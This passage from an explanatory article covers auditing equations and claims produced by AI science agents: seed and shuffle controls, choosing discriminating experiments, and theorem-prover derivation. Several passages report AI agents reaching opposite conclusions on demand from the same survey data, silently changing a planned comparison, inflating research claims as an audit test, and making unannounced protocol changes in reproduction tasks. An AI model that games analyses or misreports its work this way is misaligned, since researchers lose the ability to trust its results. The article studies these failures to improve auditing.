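Missing new measurements within its stated range is a more serious failure for an equation than lacking a derivation, because it shows that the equation is wrong there. A new law need not follow from old ones, so an equation that nobody can derive may still be right.

### Fixing the claim and testing the method

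Writing the claim down first matters more when agents do the analysis, because they can easily try many versions. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded, using defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. The first reported a small but statistically significant association (p = 0.0006), and the second reported none (p = 0.855).

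A claim can also change by accident. In an example from *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), a proposed addition to a model becomes a replacement while an agent writes the code. The score then supports a different comparison from the planned one.

The reviewer should vary the random seeds for training and for the search separately. If one trained network gives different formulas from different search seeds, either the search is unreliable or no short formula fits. If each search is stable but different networks give different formulas, the data did not determine what the networks learned. Agreement across runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because every run uses the same measurements and the same preference for short formulas.

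A run on shuffled data shows how good a formula the method finds when the data contain no real relationship. This check matters because PySR's default settings returned a complicated formula every time Guimerà and Sales-Pardo gave it a constant plus noise. If the network predicts shuffled test data well, the test answers have probably leaked into training.

A language model may also know the formula already. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control that could reveal this. Fresh agents get the same model, tools, budget and starting information as the original agent, but none of the measurements it later made. If one of them reaches the same result, those measurements were not necessary. All 96 fresh attempts failed in each of two trials on real data, though the results in those trials were tables of predictions rather than equations. If each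 attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 96 failures is (1 − p)⁹⁶. This falls below 1 percent once p exceeds 4.7 percent, so the trials do not rule out a success rate of a few percent.

### Auditing an inverse-square law

Suppose an agent measures the force between two charged beads at twenty evenly spaced distances from 1 to 2. Distillation returns F = 1/r², and the agent reports an inverse-square law. The reviewer sets the range of the claim at 0.5 to 4, because a law should hold beyond the distances the agent measured.

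The seed and control checks reveal no problems, but the list of near-equal formulas includes e^(−1.386(r − 1)). This exponential and the distilled formula both give 1 at r = 1 and 0.25 at r = 2. At r = 1.5, the distilled formula gives 0.444 and the exponential gives 0.5, a difference of 0.056. The difference never exceeds 0.07 within the range of the data.

Whether the agent's data can separate the two depends on the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and 1/r² is true, the data favour it on average by

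(sum of the squared gaps) ÷ 2σ²

nats. The squared gaps at the twenty distances add up to about 0.041. With σ = 0.02, the advantage is about 51 nats, which is overwhelming. With σ = 0.1, it is only 2 nats, or odds of about eight to one, and the wrong formula would fit better about one time in six.

The reviewer should also refit the rival's constants, as a search program would. The refitted formula, 0.95·e^(−1.46(r − 1)), typically differs from 1/r² by only about 0.02 at these distances. Noise of 0.04 is then enough to cut the odds to about ten to one.

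The network can't help decide between the exponential and 1/r², because it learned from the same twenty measurements. The reviewer can instead generate artificial data from the exponential, with the same distances and noise, and run the whole procedure on them. If the procedure still returns 1/r², the agent's original result is weak evidence for 1/r².

Checking units can't show which formula is right, because the constants in either one can have whatever units it needs. Checking limits helps little, because both forces approach zero at large distances. Only 1/r² becomes infinite at zero distance, but real beads touch before their centers meet.

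Theory is more help in choosing between 1/r² and the exponential. If a charge's influence spreads evenly in all directions and nothing absorbs it, the same total crosses every sphere centered on the charge. A sphere's area grows as r², so the force falls as 1/r². The exponential falls by a factor of e every 0.72 units of distance, and the reviewer would ask what in the laboratory has that length. In a plasma, it might be the screening length, so the argument for 1/r² depends on what surrounds the beads.

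*Complex Equation Learner* (2026) recommends testing formulas outside the range of the data, because many formulas can fit equally well within it. The best place to measure depends on the noise. The last two columns of the table show the gap divided by the noise, first for constant noise of 0.05 and then for noise equal to 5 percent of the inverse-square force.

| Distance | 1/r² | Exponential | Gap | Constant noise | Proportional noise |
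|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.444 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.047 | 0.9 | 15 |

With constant noise, a measurement at 4 is slightly less useful than another at 1.5, even though the two formulas differ fourfold at 4. The reviewer would need about ten repeats at 4 to make the gap between the formulas three times the uncertainty of the averaged measurements, whereas one measurement at 0.5 is enough to choose between them. If the noise shrinks along with the force, one measurement at either 0.5 or 4 is enough.

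Suppose the reviewer measures 3.97 at distance 0.5. This rules out the exponential but does not confirm the law out to distance 4. A force that follows 1/r² at short range and weakens faster beyond 3 would give the same result. The written claim extends to 4, so the reviewer has to measure there too, with as many repeats as the noise requires.

### Letting a program choose the experiment

With two formulas and one variable, a reviewer can work out by hand which measurement would best distinguish the formulas. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that does this for many rivals and variables. A language model proposes candidate formulas or simulations, and numerical routines fit them to the data and weight each one, favoring better fits and fewer constants. The system then runs the experiment on which the candidates' predictions differ most and updates the weights. If the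 best candidate still fits poorly, the system prompts the language model for more.

The score for a possible experiment is

sum over candidates of weight × (prediction − average prediction)² ÷ σ²

For two equally weighted candidates, this score equals (gap ÷ 2σ)². With constant noise of 0.05, the bead experiment's score is 400 at distance 0.5, 0.31 at 1.5 and 0.22 at 4.

Murphy's version for chemistry leaves out the division by σ², although the noise in those tests was proportional to the signal. In the bead example, this omission would rank 1.5 above 4 even when 4 is by far the better choice. An auditor should keep the division by σ².

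The chemistry tests used 57 simulated enzyme reactions. In each, a hidden formula determined the reaction rate from seven inputs, such as temperature, acidity and concentrations. The system started with three measurements and chose 22 more. It then predicted rates under new conditions well enough to pass in 78.4 percent of runs. LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier agent that uses PySR to find formulas, passed in 15.8 percent.

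The two systems differ in more than their choice of experiments, so a narrower comparison is more informative. On 12 of the reactions, with 15 measurements each, choosing experiments by disagreement gave about a third of the squared error that choosing them at random did. The language model's proposals also mattered, since the pass rate after 15 measurements was 33 percentage points lower when Murphy restricted the system to nine standard mechanisms.

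Murphy scored predictions rather than mechanisms because different hidden models can predict the same outcomes. In one example, LLM-AutoSciLab passed with a formula that included weak effects from five irrelevant inputs, while Murphy's system failed with a simpler formula that had the wrong shape. The method also distinguishes only between the rival models on its list, so a reviewer should add some that the agent did not consider.

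### Deriving the formula from accepted theory

Deriving a formula from a background theory connects it to all the evidence that already supports the theory. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) automates this check. The system takes measurements, axioms from the theory, a list of permitted operators, and limits on error and complexity. Symbolic regression proposes formulas from the measurements, and a theorem prover tries to derive each one from the axioms. The prover may find a proof, find a counterexample (values that satisfy the axioms but not the formula), or run out of time.

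One test used Langmuir's theory of how gas sticks to a surface. Gas at pressure p lands on the S free sites at a rate of k₁pS and leaves the q occupied sites at a rate of k₂q. In equilibrium the two rates are equal. The total number of sites is S₀ = S + q, and eliminating S gives

q = S₀Kp/(1 + Kp), where K = k₁/k₂

A search returns a formula with numbers in place of symbolic constants, such as p/(0.00927p + 0.0759). The system therefore replaces the numbers with unknown constants and checks whether the formula follows from the axioms for some positive values of those constants, which it does in this case.

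For methane on mica, the derivable formula was off by up to 12.6 percent. Another formula, (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p), was off by at most 4.9 percent, but the prover ran out of time on it. Checking the formula's limits is more decisive, because at very low pressure it gives a negative amount of gas. Still, its better fit may mean that the simple theory leaves something out. On a second dataset, the prover ran out of time on two formulas equivalent to Langmuir's version of the theory for surfaces with two kinds of site, so failing to prove a formula does not refute it.

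When the system cannot derive a formula exactly from the theory, it measures how far the formula's predictions are from the theory's, both at the data points and beyond them. For the orbits of binary stars, three candidate formulas matched the observed periods to within 0.15, 0.31 and 0.53 percent. Only the third, √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)), depended correctly on both masses and the distance when the team extended the range of each tenfold. It had the worst fit of the three, but it is almost exactly Kepler's third law, which has 1 in place of 0.9967.

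AI Descartes consults the theory only after the search has proposed its formulas. Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, use both at once. Every axiom has to be a polynomial equation or inequality, and the program looks for a polynomial law that minimises

error on the data + λ × distance from the theory

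where λ sets their relative importance. If the distance is zero, the program also returns a certificate, which shows how to build the law from the axioms.

The speed needed to escape a planet gives a short example. An object of mass m leaves a planet of mass M and radius r at speed v, with just enough energy to get away. If K is its kinetic energy and U its potential energy at the start, the axioms are

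K − ½mv² = 0,  Ur + GMm = 0,  K + U = 0

Multiply them by 2r, 2 and −2r respectively, and add. K and U cancel, which leaves

2GMm − mv²r = 0

or v = √(2GM/r). The multipliers are the certificate, and anyone can check them with school algebra.

The method can also detect a false axiom. Cory-Wright and colleagues took five correct axioms for orbits, added as a sixth an approximate formula that AI Descartes had found for planets around other stars, and let the program use at most five. With data on four binary stars, it discarded the approximate formula and returned Kepler's third law.

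Theory also reduced the data needed. The program needed 71 noise-free data points to find Kepler's law without any axioms, and 46 with only one axiom missing. With fewer points, it returned wrong formulas that fitted the data almost perfectly.

In a comparison on 17 laws, AI Hilbert recovered all 17 and PySR recovered ten, some with the right form but the wrong constants. The comparison is uneven because PySR had only data, usually ten noisy points, while AI Hilbert also had axioms, which in some cases were enough to derive the law without data.

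A derivation, like a Lean proof, is only as reliable as its assumptions. A reviewer who insists on one may also reject a real discovery. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the charges on the dust grains departed from the standard rule, a result nobody could have derived from the theory behind that rule.

### What the audit costs

The calculations take little compute for a small network. SymTorch's searches each took about ten minutes on a laptop, so ten searches on each of ten networks would take about 17 hours. Retraining a very large network ten times may be infeasible.

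Formal derivation quickly becomes demanding in computing time and memory. AI Hilbert took four hours to set up the problem of confirming a formula for the power of gravitational waves and seven seconds to solve it, on a system with 640 gigabytes of memory. It also can't handle most theories that involve differential equations or integrals. Cornelio and colleagues add that few scientific theories exist as machine-readable axioms, so someone usually has to write them out.

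New measurements will often cost the most, so it makes sense to check the formula's units and test it against existing data first. A formula that fails either check needs no new experiment.

Good records also save work. When repeating a study would be too expensive, Ding and colleagues suggest checking whether its records would allow someone to repeat it. Of the AI scientists they surveyed, 83 percent disclosed code but only 38 percent disclosed random seeds and traces of what the agents did. *AutoSR* (2026) describes a search program that keeps the competing formulas and their evidence along with the top-ranked formula. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing agents' full reasoning, data and code, at least temporarily.

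Other agents can read such records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) inflated the results in 25 of 50 research claims and asked audit agents to find the inflated ones. The agents did better with DiscoveryAgent's structured records than with records from two other systems. Agents are less dependable at repeating the experiments. In 30 reproduction tasks in *Beyond Execution* (2026), the most common failure was an incomplete run, and the second most common was an unannounced change to the protocol. A reviewer who only checks that the code ran without errors would miss both.

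### When the laboratory keeps the network private

Outsiders can test whether an equation holds as a law of nature without seeing the network. They can make new measurements, check the equation's units and limits, and try to derive it. If the data are public, they can also look for competing equations and hidden relations between variables.

To check the equation against the network, auditors need at least query access, meaning they can submit inputs and receive the outputs. They can then measure fidelity and search for the worst disagreement. But they cannot repeat the training or find out whether the laboratory trained fifty networks and reported the one with the neatest formula.

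An independent body could do those checks in confidence. In Ning and colleagues' protocol, an outside authority approves the question in advance, keeps the test data sealed and secures records before the run starts. The protocol is designed for a laboratory that may try to cheat, for example by hiding failed runs or looking at scores early. It remains a proposal, because the team ran its own trials and no outside authority certified them.

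If a laboratory refuses both query access and an independent audit, reviewers can still accept the equation based on other evidence, but they have no basis for using it to predict what the network will do.

### Claims with no short equation

A cell's response to a drug can depend on hundreds of interacting molecules and may have no short formula. The DNA pattern that Anthropic's agents reported in viruses is not an equation. Forcing such a claim into a formula can discard most of what the network learned, as happened when Yao and colleagues compressed their model of molecules on metal surfaces.

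Most of the checks still work without an equation. The reviewer can specify the claim in advance, vary the random seeds, shuffle the data and test new conditions. The claim needs a list of predictions about interventions in place of a formula, such as which gene a researcher could remove to stop a response and which genes could be removed without affecting it.

Fa and Culjak argue that AI agents' conclusions from existing biological data should count only as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. They want agents to focus on trying to disprove their own conclusions, which now takes almost no resources. But reanalysing the same data can't replace an experiment designed to distinguish between competing explanations.

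People can also test parts of a model even if no single formula describes the whole. Murphy used simulated diabetes patients, each with 13 hidden variables. After six episodes of meals and insulin doses for each patient, the system built models with at most six hidden variables. These models predicted glucose under new meals and doses better than the language models and standard statistical methods in the comparison. A reviewer could test one part at a time, for example by changing the timing of an injection to check the delay before insulin acts. But the hidden variables are not unique, so the reviewer should trust the predicted responses more than the labels on the parts.
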